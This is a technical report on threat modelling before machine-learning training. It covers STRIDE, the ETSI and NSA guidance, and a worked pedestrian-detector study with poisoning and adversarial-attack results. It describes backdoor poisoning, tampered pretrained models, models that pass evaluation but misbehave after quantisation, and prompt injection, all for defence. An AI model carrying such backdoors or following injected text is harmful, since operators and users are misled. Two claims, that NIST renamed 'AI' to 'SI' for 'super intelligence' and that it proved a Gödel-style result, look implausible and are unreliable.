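# Threat modelling before machine-learning training, and what late security fixes cost

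## What threat modelling is and where it falls in building a model

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how, and deciding what to do about it, preferably while the design can still change. The result is a threat model, a structured account of the system's parts, the possible attackers and their methods, and the planned responses. The method developed in ordinary software engineering, much of it at Microsoft from about 1999, and security teams have since applied it to machine learning. Training a machine-learning model adjusts its weights, which are numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. An attacker who can alter the examples can therefore change what the model does without changing any code, so a threat model for machine learning has to cover the data as well as the program.

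### Four questions and a diagram

Most current practice follows four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well? Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, refined them between 2006 and 2014. The first question in his book was "What are you building?" (Packt, *How To Use This Book*). *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains that the wording changed because "building" encourages teams to re-examine everything that already exists, where changes are expensive, and to reopen old decisions endlessly.

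The narrower wording has a drawback in machine learning, where many teams start from a model that somebody else trained. They are not working on that model in Shostack's sense, but whatever it learned elsewhere goes into their product. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) address this by telling teams to list every third party in their supply chain, including data providers and suppliers of ready-made models, and to ask how they verify that each one is trustworthy.

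Teams usually describe what they are working on with a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses four kinds of element: processes, which compute; data stores, which hold files or databases; data flows, which carry data from place to place; and interactors, which are the people and outside services at the system's edges. For an image classifier, the diagram might begin with public websites and a script that downloads pictures from them into a folder. A training program reads the folder and writes a file of weights, and a server loads that file and classifies pictures that customers send in.

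On top of this the team draws trust boundaries, usually as dotted lines. Shostack (2017), in *Threat Modeling*, places the boundary at the edge of what the team directly controls, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* adds that data crossing it may need to be checked or blocked. In the classifier, the boundary between the server and its customers is obvious. The one between the public websites and the download script is easier to miss, because people tend to think of training data as raw material. Marshall and colleagues want teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider. They give the example of a company that scrapes oil-futures figures from a well-known, trusted site. An attacker who breaks into the site's database can alter the figures at will, even though every system inside the company works as designed.

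### Six kinds of threat

To work out what can go wrong, teams usually use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types whose initials make up the name. The team goes through the diagram and asks whether any of the six applies to each element. Most of the examples below adapt entries in *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a worked threat model from the security blog Embrace The Red for "Husky AI", a small classifier that recognises huskies.

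- **Spoofing**, a false claim of identity: an attacker poses as the image provider and feeds the download script pictures of the attacker's choosing.
- **Tampering**, an unauthorised change: an intruder alters the training images on disk.
- **Repudiation**, denial of an action: someone replaces the model file on the live server and later denies it, and no log exists to settle the matter.
- **Information disclosure**, a leak: an outsider copies the file of weights.
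- **Denial of service**, making a system unusable: an intruder deletes the training images just before a training run.
- **Elevation of privilege**, gaining rights one should not have: a malformed picture exploits a bug in the image-processing code and gives its sender control of the training machine.

STRIDE handles these attacks on files, connections and accounts well, but attacks on what the model has learned fit its categories less neatly. An adversarial example, for instance, is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model err. The Husky AI post hesitantly classes it as spoofing, but the post's appendix lists it under tampering. Marshall and colleagues liken it to elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. The disagreement does little harm once the threat is on the list, and Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry about which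 label they choose. A more serious risk is that a team working through STRIDE's six categories may never think of the attack. Microsoft acknowledges a similar limit for software in general, saying that STRIDE helps novices but can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, try to make STRIDE fit machine learning by redefining the security property that each threat violates. They define availability as the model producing useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise. If bad data reduces a classifier to guessing, that counts as a denial of service, even if the server answers every request on time. They define confidentiality even more strictly, by comparing the model with a second one trained on the same data but with one entry replaced by a random one. The original model is confidential if someone who observes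 it at work can infer no more about the replaced entry than someone who observes the second model. A model that recites a patient's record from its training data fails this test, even if nobody stole a file.

### Deciding what to do, and judging the result

A team can mitigate a threat, eliminate it, accept it or transfer the risk to someone else. Husky AI has small examples of most of these. Its author considered storing a cryptographic hash of each training image, a short code computed from the file, to detect tampering, because the code changes if the file changes. The system's design eliminated the threat of poisoning through customers' uploads, because the system did not learn from them. The author accepted the risk that someone would steal the weights, since only an upload limit on the code-sharing site GitHub had prevented their publication. The system did not yet have any protection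 against someone who changed the model file and denied it.

Shostack says it is easy to check that each step took place but hard to judge how well the team did it. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, ask only whether the job was "good enough". Hernan and colleagues admitted in 2006 that the field had no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. One practical check is adversarial testing, which means attacking one's own model or pipeline to find weaknesses. Microsoft's modelling software had generated 96 possible threats for Husky AI, and the blog's review produced a list of nine to try as real attacks.

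A threat model written before training is a first version that the team will have to revisit, because a new attack may undo the defences in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers can give for some of their methods. Most defences are used because they appear to work. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

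### Where attacks enter

A model's lifecycle runs from planning through data collection, training, testing, deployment and operation to retirement. The number of stages varies by author. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models into two stages, training and deployment. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 stages, with a new one starting wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they can reach or how they reach it.

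In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy, open for comment until 18 December. The draft still classifies attacks by type of learning method, lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It now focuses on agentic systems, which are models that take actions through tools, and indexes attacks on them separately. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The 2025 definitions apply until NIST finishes the draft.

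During planning, the team makes choices that determine which attacks will be possible, such as where the data will come from, whether to start from someone else's model, and whether to learn from what users type. An attacker has nothing to corrupt yet, and threat modelling belongs here chiefly because changing one of these choices still takes little more than a discussion. Planning can also go wrong without an attacker. Mauri and Damiani observe that requirements can fail, for instance when nobody has considered how serious an information leak would be.

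Data poisoning enters during data collection, when an attacker places harmful examples in the training data to make the model learn something the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several aims. Availability poisoning degrades the model as a whole. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on a few chosen inputs; Marshall and colleagues describe attackers who submit antivirus software as malware so that a classifier learns to block it. Backdoor poisoning teaches a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The attacker must get the poisoned examples into training and later present the trigger to the finished model. In clean-label attacks, the attacker does not choose the labels on the poisoned examples, so a reviewer who looks only for wrong labels may miss the poisoning.

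Training often happens in two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on broad data. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that adapts the pretrained model to a task. Because pretraining is expensive, many organisations download a pretrained model and only fine-tune it, and the model they download can already have a backdoor in its weights. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker's direct control of a model's parameters "model poisoning", to distinguish it from data poisoning. Attackers can also interfere with fine-tuning itself. For language models, Batzolis and colleagues separate the people who write example answers from those who rank the model's answers by preference, because a dishonest member of either group would corrupt different material. Attackers can also target the validation data, which a team uses to decide when to stop training. According to Mauri and Damiani, changing a single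 item may be enough to cut training short.

Testing can catch some of this, but a backdoored model will usually pass a test set without the trigger. Attackers can also tamper with the test set or build a model to behave well under evaluation. Batzolis and colleagues cite models that look harmless at full numerical precision but misbehave after quantisation, a routine step that stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. If a team tests the model before quantisation and ships it afterwards, it hasn't tested the version its customers use.

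At deployment, someone may replace the finished model file while it is being transferred. A cryptographic signature would reveal the replacement, but many models are still distributed without one because signing standards are not widely adopted.

Once the model is in operation, attackers no longer need access to the training data or the weights. Attacks with adversarial examples, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, change only the model's inputs. Other attacks extract information through ordinary queries. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set, data extraction recovers training data from the model's outputs, and model extraction recovers information about the model itself. Language models are also open to prompt injection, where the attacker's text, sometimes hidden in a web page or document that the model reads, overrides the operator's instructions.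 If a team retrains on user feedback, hostile feedback becomes training data for the next version.

Batzolis and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they compared leave out the model's retirement. Yet a forgotten copy of the weights or the training data is as open to theft as one still in use, and probably less closely watched.

### Flaws in code and flaws in weights

Suppose the malformed picture in the STRIDE list works and its sender takes over the training machine. An engineer can correct the faulty lines in the image-processing code, run the tests and release a new version without changing the rest of the program. Now suppose instead that someone slips doctored pictures into the training folder, and the classifier learns to label anything with a yellow square in the corner as a husky. Training adjusted a great many weights in response to all the pictures together, so that rule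 is spread across weights the model also uses to classify pictures correctly. An engineer can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

The team can still put a filter that rejects yellow squares in front of the model, if it knows the trigger. It can train the model further to try to overwrite the rule. It can also quarantine the bad pictures and retrain, the remedy Marshall and colleagues give for poisoned data, if someone can trace which pictures were bad. Each of these is a late fix, a security change that a team makes after the relevant training run has finished. Lateness is relative to the run, so a team that finds a backdoor in a pretrained model it downloaded is already late for pretraining, even if it has not begun its own fine-tuning.

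Batzolis and colleagues judge that security decisions made while building the model are the hardest to reverse in the lifecycle, and that controls added at deployment can seldom repair a compromise on their own. This is a reasoned opinion based on earlier literature, as they ran no experiments. The contrast with software is also easy to exaggerate, because a machine-learning pipeline contains a good deal of ordinary code whose flaws can be patched, and some software flaws are hard to fix too. Shostack notes that changing a file format or interface that other programs depend on forces one change after another. Only experiments can show how hard a learned flaw is to remove, and the answer may differ between kinds of flaw.

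This report therefore needs evidence from actual cases to show what a team does in early threat modelling and whether anyone has measured the added cost of acting late. Shostack and Microsoft both assert that acting early is cheaper, but neither gives a figure.

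## What standards and security agencies ask for before training

Governments and standards bodies now give much the same advice as Shostack and Microsoft, which is to think about attacks before training starts. Two documents from 2025 set it out in detail. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) is a European standard, and *AI Data Security* is guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with five other agencies. Neither measures what it costs to act late.

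### Who wrote them, and whom they bind

ETSI (2026) describes itself as an independent, not-for-profit body with more than 900 member organisations, and the European Union recognises it as one of three European standards organisations. Its technical committee on securing AI produced the standard, but much of the text comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which had nearly identical provisions in January 2025. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April and adopted the European standard on 8 December. Between those dates, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), it gathered comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries.

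Most of the requirements apply to developers (who create or adapt a model), system operators (who put it to use) and data custodians (who control the data). One company can be all three. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model is adapting it, so the team counts as a developer. Academics who build systems only for research are outside the scope.

The ETSI standard's requirements apply to organisations that choose or agree to follow it. Many of its provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation, but the UK government defines "shall" as a requirement of a voluntary code. National standards bodies had to adopt the European text and withdraw any conflicting standards by 30 September 2026, but companies have no such duty. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under "Directives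 or regulations". ETSI hopes the standard will help companies comply with the cybersecurity parts of the EU's AI Act, but a committee of two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin that law.

In January 2026 ETSI was still developing a procedure for assessing conformity, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a note from the British technology trade association techUK. Pressure to conform may come through contracts instead, because ETSI recommends that anyone who hires an outside provider make sure the provider follows the standard too.

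The joint guidance has no legal force either. The NSA wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as US defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of these readers will never train a large model, so much of the advice concerns data and models from third parties. For instance, the agencies urge caution with any third-party foundation model (a large model that others adapt) unless its developers certify that its training data contained no known compromised data.

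### The European standard's requirements

ETSI defines threat modelling as a process for identifying and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases". Development includes training, so a team could meet this definition without starting before it. But when deciding whether to create an AI system, the developer or operator has to document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and the strategies for mitigating them, under provision 5.1.2-1. ETSI does not call this assessment a threat model, but it covers the first three of Shostack's four questions while the team can still drop the project or solve the problem without machine learning. For a husky classifier, the assessment might record that the pictures come from public websites, that strangers can alter them, and that the team will therefore use only sites it has reason to trust.

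Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that their threat modelling address attacks specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker works back from a model's outputs to sensitive information about its training data. Poisoning has to happen before training ends. The other two attacks target a finished model, but what they can reveal depends on the data it was trained on. A hospital that considers them during planning can strip names from its records before the model learns from them.

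ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system does not need, such as the ability to read images in a model that will handle only text. The standard does not prescribe STRIDE or any other threat-modelling method. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of ways to meet each provision.

Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires the team to repeat threat modelling for risks that arise when it adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the lifecycle. The requirement extends well beyond the design and development phases in ETSI's own definition of threat modelling. For example, if Husky AI's operator later switched on learning from customers' uploads, the poisoning threat that the design had eliminated would return, and the original threat model would be wrong.

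Under provision 5.1.3-1.3 of the ETSI standard, system operators choose controls based on several considerations, including implementation cost and the company's risk tolerance. An operator may therefore identify a threat and decide that a control against it is too expensive. To decide well, the operator would need to know what dealing with the threat later would cost, and ETSI offers no way to estimate that.

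### Threat modelling as the first stage

The NSA and its partners organise their advice around six lifecycle stages taken from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Their table matches each stage with security work and the data risks the guidance covers. The version here shortens the lists of security work.

| Stage | Security work | Data risks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and Design | Threat modelling, security protocols, privacy by design | Data supply chain |
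| Collect and Process Data | Data integrity, authenticity, access controls | Supply chain, maliciously modified data |
| Build and Use Model | Protection from tampering, secure training | Supply chain, maliciously modified data |
| Verify and Validate | Security testing, adversarial testing | Supply chain, maliciously modified data |
| Deploy and Use | Access controls, monitoring for anomalies | Supply chain, maliciously modified data, data drift |
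| Operate and Monitor | Continuous risk assessment, incident response planning | Supply chain, maliciously modified data, data drift |

Data drift is a change over time in a model's inputs that makes them less like its training data. Threat modelling appears only in the first row, and the agencies do not explain how to do it. Adversarial testing comes three rows later, at a stage when the team has a model to attack.

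The Open Source Security Foundation's August 2025 whitepaper, *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, gives threat modelling the same position. Security researchers at Ericsson and Dell wrote it as a practical guide for people who build machine-learning pipelines. Its lifecycle has nine stages, from planning and design through data engineering and experimentation to serving and monitoring, with regular retraining on new data. Threat modelling opens the planning stage. The team sets its objectives, identifies risks such as model theft, and chooses tools and controls.

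The whitepaper also assigns each of ten machine-learning risks, listed by OWASP, a group known for its rankings of common security flaws, to the stages where it can arise. Planning is the only stage that gets all ten, on the grounds that a gap in the plan can expose any later stage. Some of the whitepaper's examples support starting early better than others. In one, nobody plans a limit on queries, and an attacker asks the model enough questions to build a copy of it, but a team can add a query limit to a live service. A better example is the team that never plans to check a pretrained model it has downloaded. If the model has a backdoor, the team may build its whole product on it.

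### No figure for the cost of delay

Of the three publishers, only OpenSSF claims outright that late security work costs more. Its introduction says that software companies used to leave security until the end, so flaws survived until deployment, "significantly increasing risks and remediation costs". That passage is about ordinary software. Near the end of the paper, in advice on winning over reluctant colleagues, OpenSSF warns that without protection across the whole lifecycle, security and privacy problems in AI systems could arise later "at a greater overall cost". It gives no figure and cites no study for either claim. It concedes that security measures can slow development at first and tells readers to "demonstrate" that early work reduces later problems, but it provides no demonstration they could use.

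ETSI does not claim that late security fixes cost more, and mentions cost only in relation to implementing a control. The only sums of money in the joint guidance are what an attacker might pay for expired web domains to poison a dataset. The NSA and its partners come closest to a claim about delay when they discuss data drift, which is not an attack. They say that drift becomes "increasingly difficult to correct" if ignored, but give no measurements.

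They also call it essential to build data management into an AI system's design from the beginning. To support this, they cite a NIST recommendation on hash-based digital signature schemes, which has nothing to do with when a team should plan. Late fixes may still cost more, but the claim in these documents is only an opinion.

### The reasons for starting early

One reason the documents give for addressing security before training is that choices about data are hard to reverse. The NSA and its partners suggest countering a small amount of poisoned data by adding enough clean examples to outnumber it, but note that this works only during training and can't fix an existing model. ETSI tells developers to provide security patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot.

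Yet both documents also include late fixes. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, and the agencies suggest using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want, to undo some of a model's measured statistical bias. ETSI and the agencies evidently regard some learned faults as correctable, but they do not say how much harder correction is than prevention.

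Another reason is that poisoning is hard to detect afterwards. ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document where public training data came from. OpenSSF adds that current techniques for explaining a model's decisions have limited ability to reveal hidden backdoors. In supply-chain guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies judge that prevention often works better than detection against risks in data.

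Poisoning can be hard to find even before training. The Australian centre says the size and complexity of datasets can hide it, especially if the data was already compromised at its source. The NSA and its partners call filtering data for foundation models a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. These limits support choosing sources carefully more than they support relying on an inspection before training.

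The third reason is that some controls do not work retroactively. A log cannot record what happened before it was switched on, and an image poisoned before its cryptographic hash was computed will pass every later hash check. ETSI's design requirements include creating an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more broadly in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that teams should build monitoring and control into a system's architecture from the start rather than retrofit them, because failures can stem from decisions made long before anyone wrote code.

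A team also cannot count on recreating the missing history by rerunning the process. OpenSSF warns that a machine-learning pipeline is unlikely to produce exactly the same model twice, and advises teams to save snapshots of their data, settings and software.

The argument about records needs the least experimental support, because a record nobody made is missing whatever a late fix costs. It supports early record-keeping more directly than it supports a full threat model, although a team that has thought about attacks will have a better idea of what to record.

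### When an early threat model goes out of date

A threat model written during planning is only a first version. OpenSSF acknowledges that new attacks may succeed even against recently developed models. Majumdar and colleagues add that some behaviour emerges only after long use or when a system's components interact, so a team working from a diagram may not foresee it.

Standards bodies and security agencies advise teams to keep revising their security assessments. ETSI recommends reviewing the threat model regularly and treating any major update as a new version of the model, with fresh security testing. The NSA and its partners call for continuous risk assessment during operation, and for new validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also asks for initial and ongoing assessments.

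ETSI's standard requires teams to repeat threat modelling when they add a new setting to the system, but it only recommends regular reviews and sets no interval for them. If researchers publish a new attack while the team changes nothing, no provision explicitly requires the team to reopen its threat model. The standard does require organisations to keep the AI content of their staff security training up to date, for example when substantial new threats emerge.

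Revising a threat model also doesn't change what a trained model has already learned. Suppose the husky team hears of a new kind of poisoning six months after training. It can add the threat to its list and screen the pictures for the next run, but the model in service has already learned from the old ones. To find out whether that model is affected, the team will probably need the original pictures and a record of where each one came from.

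## A threat model worked through for a pedestrian detector

In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a framework for doing security work at every stage of the lifecycle. Unlike ETSI or the NSA and its partners, they apply their advice to a particular model, a program of the kind a self-driving car might use to find pedestrians in street photographs. They drew up a threat model, chose defences, and attacked the detector with and without the defences. The article appeared in *Empirical Software Engineering* (Carleton University, *New Publication*, 2026).

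The detector comes from *VLPD* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), and Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it. Pedestrian detectors tend to mistake traffic signs for people and to miss people who are far away or partly hidden, so Liu and colleagues also trained theirs to recognise surroundings such as buildings and trees. Labelling every patch of street by hand would have been expensive, so they used CLIP, a pretrained model that matches pictures with text. A frozen copy of CLIP scores each patch of a photograph against phrases such as "a picture of a tree", and the scores serve as rough labels (pseudo-labels) for training the detector. The part of the detector that processes images also starts with CLIP's weights, so a flaw in CLIP could reach the detector through either the pseudo-labels or the weights.

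### The parts and their threats

The system's data-flow diagram has sixteen elements: two outside parties, four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. The outside parties are the source of the images and the supplier of pretrained models. One process extracts features (numerical descriptions of each part of a picture), one produces the pseudo-labels, one trains the detector, and one runs it on new images. The first data flow brings in the raw images.

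Zhang and colleagues considered all six STRIDE threats for each element, which makes 96 combinations, and rated the likelihood of each as high (H), medium (M) or low (L).

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image source | H | H | L | L | M | L |
| Supplier of pretrained models | M | M | L | L | L | L |
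| Feature extraction | L | M | L | M | M | M |
| Pseudo-label production | L | M | L | M | M | M |
| Detector training | L | M | M | M | M | M |
| Detector in use | L | M | M | M | H | M |
| First data flow (raw images) | H | H | L | L | H | L |
| Data flows 2 to 6 | L | M | L | L | M | L |
| Data flow 7 | L | M | L | M | M | L |
| Each of the three data stores | L | M | M | M | L | L |

Only six of the 96 ratings are high. The original table also uses colours to show how bad the damage would be, from inconvenience to injury or heavy financial loss. A security engineer judged likelihood from known attack patterns and a system architect judged the damage, without any count of how often such attacks happen.

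The image source rates high for spoofing and tampering because the team does not control it and everything else depends on it. An attacker who poses as the source or alters genuine pictures can introduce poisoned pictures during training, or adversarial examples once the detector is in use. The first data flow also rates high for both threats because it carries those pictures into the system, where the errors spread to feature extraction and then to the pseudo-labels. This flow rates high for denial of service as well, since no later step can run without images.

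The table is less clear about adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues write that these pose a high risk to the detector in use, but the detector's row lists a low risk of spoofing and a medium risk of tampering. They classify the attack mainly as spoofing of the image source. As with Husky AI, the category matters little, but a team that read only the detector's row might underrate the threat.

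### From a threat to a test

Zhang and colleagues connect adversarial examples to one of their six security goals, the integrity of data flow and processing. This goal requires data to stay accurate and consistent at every step, and manipulated inputs to become less able to mislead the model. They propose three controls. Checksums and digital signatures reveal changes made to data in transit, but not changes made earlier. Input validation tries to reject suspicious images. Adversarial training includes adversarial examples in training so that the model learns to resist them.

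The team chose adversarial training after its data scientist showed that a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, worked. Such a demonstration needs a trained model, either an earlier version or someone else's, so even a threat model written during planning may depend on adversarial testing of an existing model.

The last step is to test the finished model. The security policy that Zhang and colleagues wrote requires the team to attack every model before it goes into production, and the model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance. The policy also requires signed records of each model's training lineage.

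### How the test attacks work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. A model's loss, L, is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Ordinary training changes the weights, θ, to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the picture, x, to raise it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

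Here y is the correct answer, and the gradient ∇ₓ L shows how the loss changes with a small increase in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so the attack moves every value up or down by the same amount, ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can matter by looking at a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker changes every input by ε and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all the changes push the total the same way. The total then shifts by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. For an ε of 0.03 and an m of 0.001, the shift is 0.003 with a hundred inputs but 30 with a million. Goodfellow and colleagues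 argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the attack to work. With an ε of 0.25, one of their networks for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The attack needs only one gradient calculation, so the test takes little compute but is also easy to pass. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) says the attack was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works. The test can therefore show that a model is vulnerable, but not that it would withstand a stronger attack.

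Zhang and colleagues also use DeepFool, which works in several steps, each time treating the boundary between two answers as flat and heading for the nearest point on it. When it has found a small change r that reaches the boundary, it adds (1 + ξ)r to the picture to go slightly past it. The policy sets the test strength at up to 0.03 for both ε and ξ. Here ε caps how much any pixel can change, whereas ξ only makes the change DeepFool found up to 3% larger, whatever its size.

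### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the aim of adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, for instance any change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The inner problem is to find, for each picture, the change δ in S that raises the loss most. E averages the resulting loss over all pictures, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimise that average. If the loss stays low even for the worst change in S, no attack within S can fool the model. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S, so the team has to decide which attackers it is worried about before it can train.

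Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size, α:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

The clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01. Two upward steps take it to 0.52. A third would take it to 0.53, so clipping returns it to 0.52. If the gradient for that pixel then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 0.51. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with one step and α equal to ε. Several steps usually do more damage because the attack recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points and found that the loss soon levelled off at similar values. They conjecture that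 other attacks using only gradients will not do much better.

During training, the program attacks each batch of pictures with K such steps, then updates the weights once, using the attacked versions. Each attack step needs a full pass forward through the network and back, and so does the update. Ordinary training needs only the update, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation, as *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out. *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves out the update and gives the slowdown as typically a factor of K. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the 2019 paper lists 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, which is 6.9 times as long.

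Shafahi and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of this cost. Their method uses each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the picture. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack builds up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the whole dataset. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, and the model classified 46.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step version. On unaltered pictures, the two versions were about 86% and 87% accurate, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. Training only on fast gradient sign examples also saves money, but it works less well because the resulting models do not resist PGD.

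Adversarial training has to happen inside a training run because the attack depends on the current weights, and every update changes them. A team that added one fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data would be training the model to resist attacks on an older version of itself. Goodfellow and colleagues continually regenerated their examples for this reason, and cut the error rate on digits altered by the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training changes the model's weights, but encryption, access controls and logs, which are among the ten controls that Zhang and colleagues propose, operate outside the model, so a team can add them after training.

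A team could still fine-tune a finished model on adversarial examples, but this late fix would need the same extra passes for every batch. Zhang and colleagues introduced their defence early for the detector, but it came late for CLIP because CLIP's pretraining was over before they began.

Some related choices, such as the size of the network, are harder to postpone. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures. A team that learns this after training a small network may have to start again with a larger one.

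### What the defences did

Zhang and colleagues used CityPersons, a set of street photographs from 27 cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. Their poisoning attack moves the labelled centre of a pedestrian onto something else, such as a tree or a streetlight, so that the detector learns to detect pedestrians where there are none. In the main test, the attack moved each label with a 10% probability, although some kinds of poisoning require changing far less than 10% of the data.

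The defended detector combined four techniques:

- CutMix pastes patches of one training picture into another, together with their labels, which dilutes poisoned examples.
- Early stopping ends training when results on the validation data stop improving.
- Adversarial training used PGD with an ε of 0.02.
- Distillation transfers what one model has learned to another after training.

Zhang and colleagues count CutMix and early stopping as input validation, though neither technique inspects or rejects an input.

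The detector's score is its log-average miss rate. A detector that reports doubtful shapes will miss fewer pedestrians but raise more false alarms, so the score is the geometric mean of the share of pedestrians missed at nine levels of false alarms, from one per hundred images to one per image. A lower score is better. The table gives the scores for pedestrians who are more than 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, with ε and ξ both at 0.03.

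| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning (10%) | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and fast gradient sign | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| Fast gradient sign and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The rebuilt detector's miss rate is close to the 9.4% that Liu and colleagues reported for the original. With no attack, the defences add 1.5 percentage points to the miss rate, which means about 15% more missed pedestrians. They help a great deal under every attack. Whether the defences are worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, and the STRIDE ratings are only guesses at that.

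Adversarial training seems to account for much of the benefit. When 15% of the labels were at risk of poisoning, the detector with all four techniques missed about 22% of pedestrians. It missed 30% with only early stopping and adversarial training, 35% with only CutMix, and 40% with only distillation. In some other tests, early stopping and adversarial training together did as well as all four techniques, or better. Zhang and colleagues did not separate their effects, so some of the benefit may come from early stopping.

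Combining defences does not always help. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 defences, got 11 working in a common test system and tried about 700 combinations. Some defences weakened others, and the outcome depended on the lifecycle stage at which each was applied and on the order within a stage. The four techniques might therefore protect the detector better or worse if a team added them later.

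The defended detectors also took longer to train. In a separate comparison, the undefended detector settled after 290 passes through the training set. With early stopping and adversarial training, it needed 320 passes at an ε of 0.02 and 450 at 0.04. The miss rates were 11.3%, 16.35% and 23.65% respectively, so preparing for a stronger attacker made the detector considerably worse. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the undefended detector scored 11.3% here and 9.9% in the main test. The number of passes also understates the extra computation, because each adversarial pass takes K + 1 times as much as an ordinary one. With seven attack steps, the 320 adversarial passes would take nearly nine times as much computation as the 290 ordinary ones.

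In use, the protected system took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. Input validation, which Zhang and colleagues found adds 5 to 8 milliseconds per image, is a likelier cause than adversarial training. They attribute longer running times to adversarial training, but it changes the values of the weights and not their number, so it should not slow a model down by itself.

### Does the detector pass its own test?

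The policy requires a model to keep 80% of its baseline performance under attack, so whether a detector passes depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the measure is the share of pedestrians found, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The undefended detector finds 90.1% without an attack, and 80% of that is 72.1%, so the miss rate may rise to 27.9%. By this measure, the defended detector passes against every attack in the table, but the undefended one fails against the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool.

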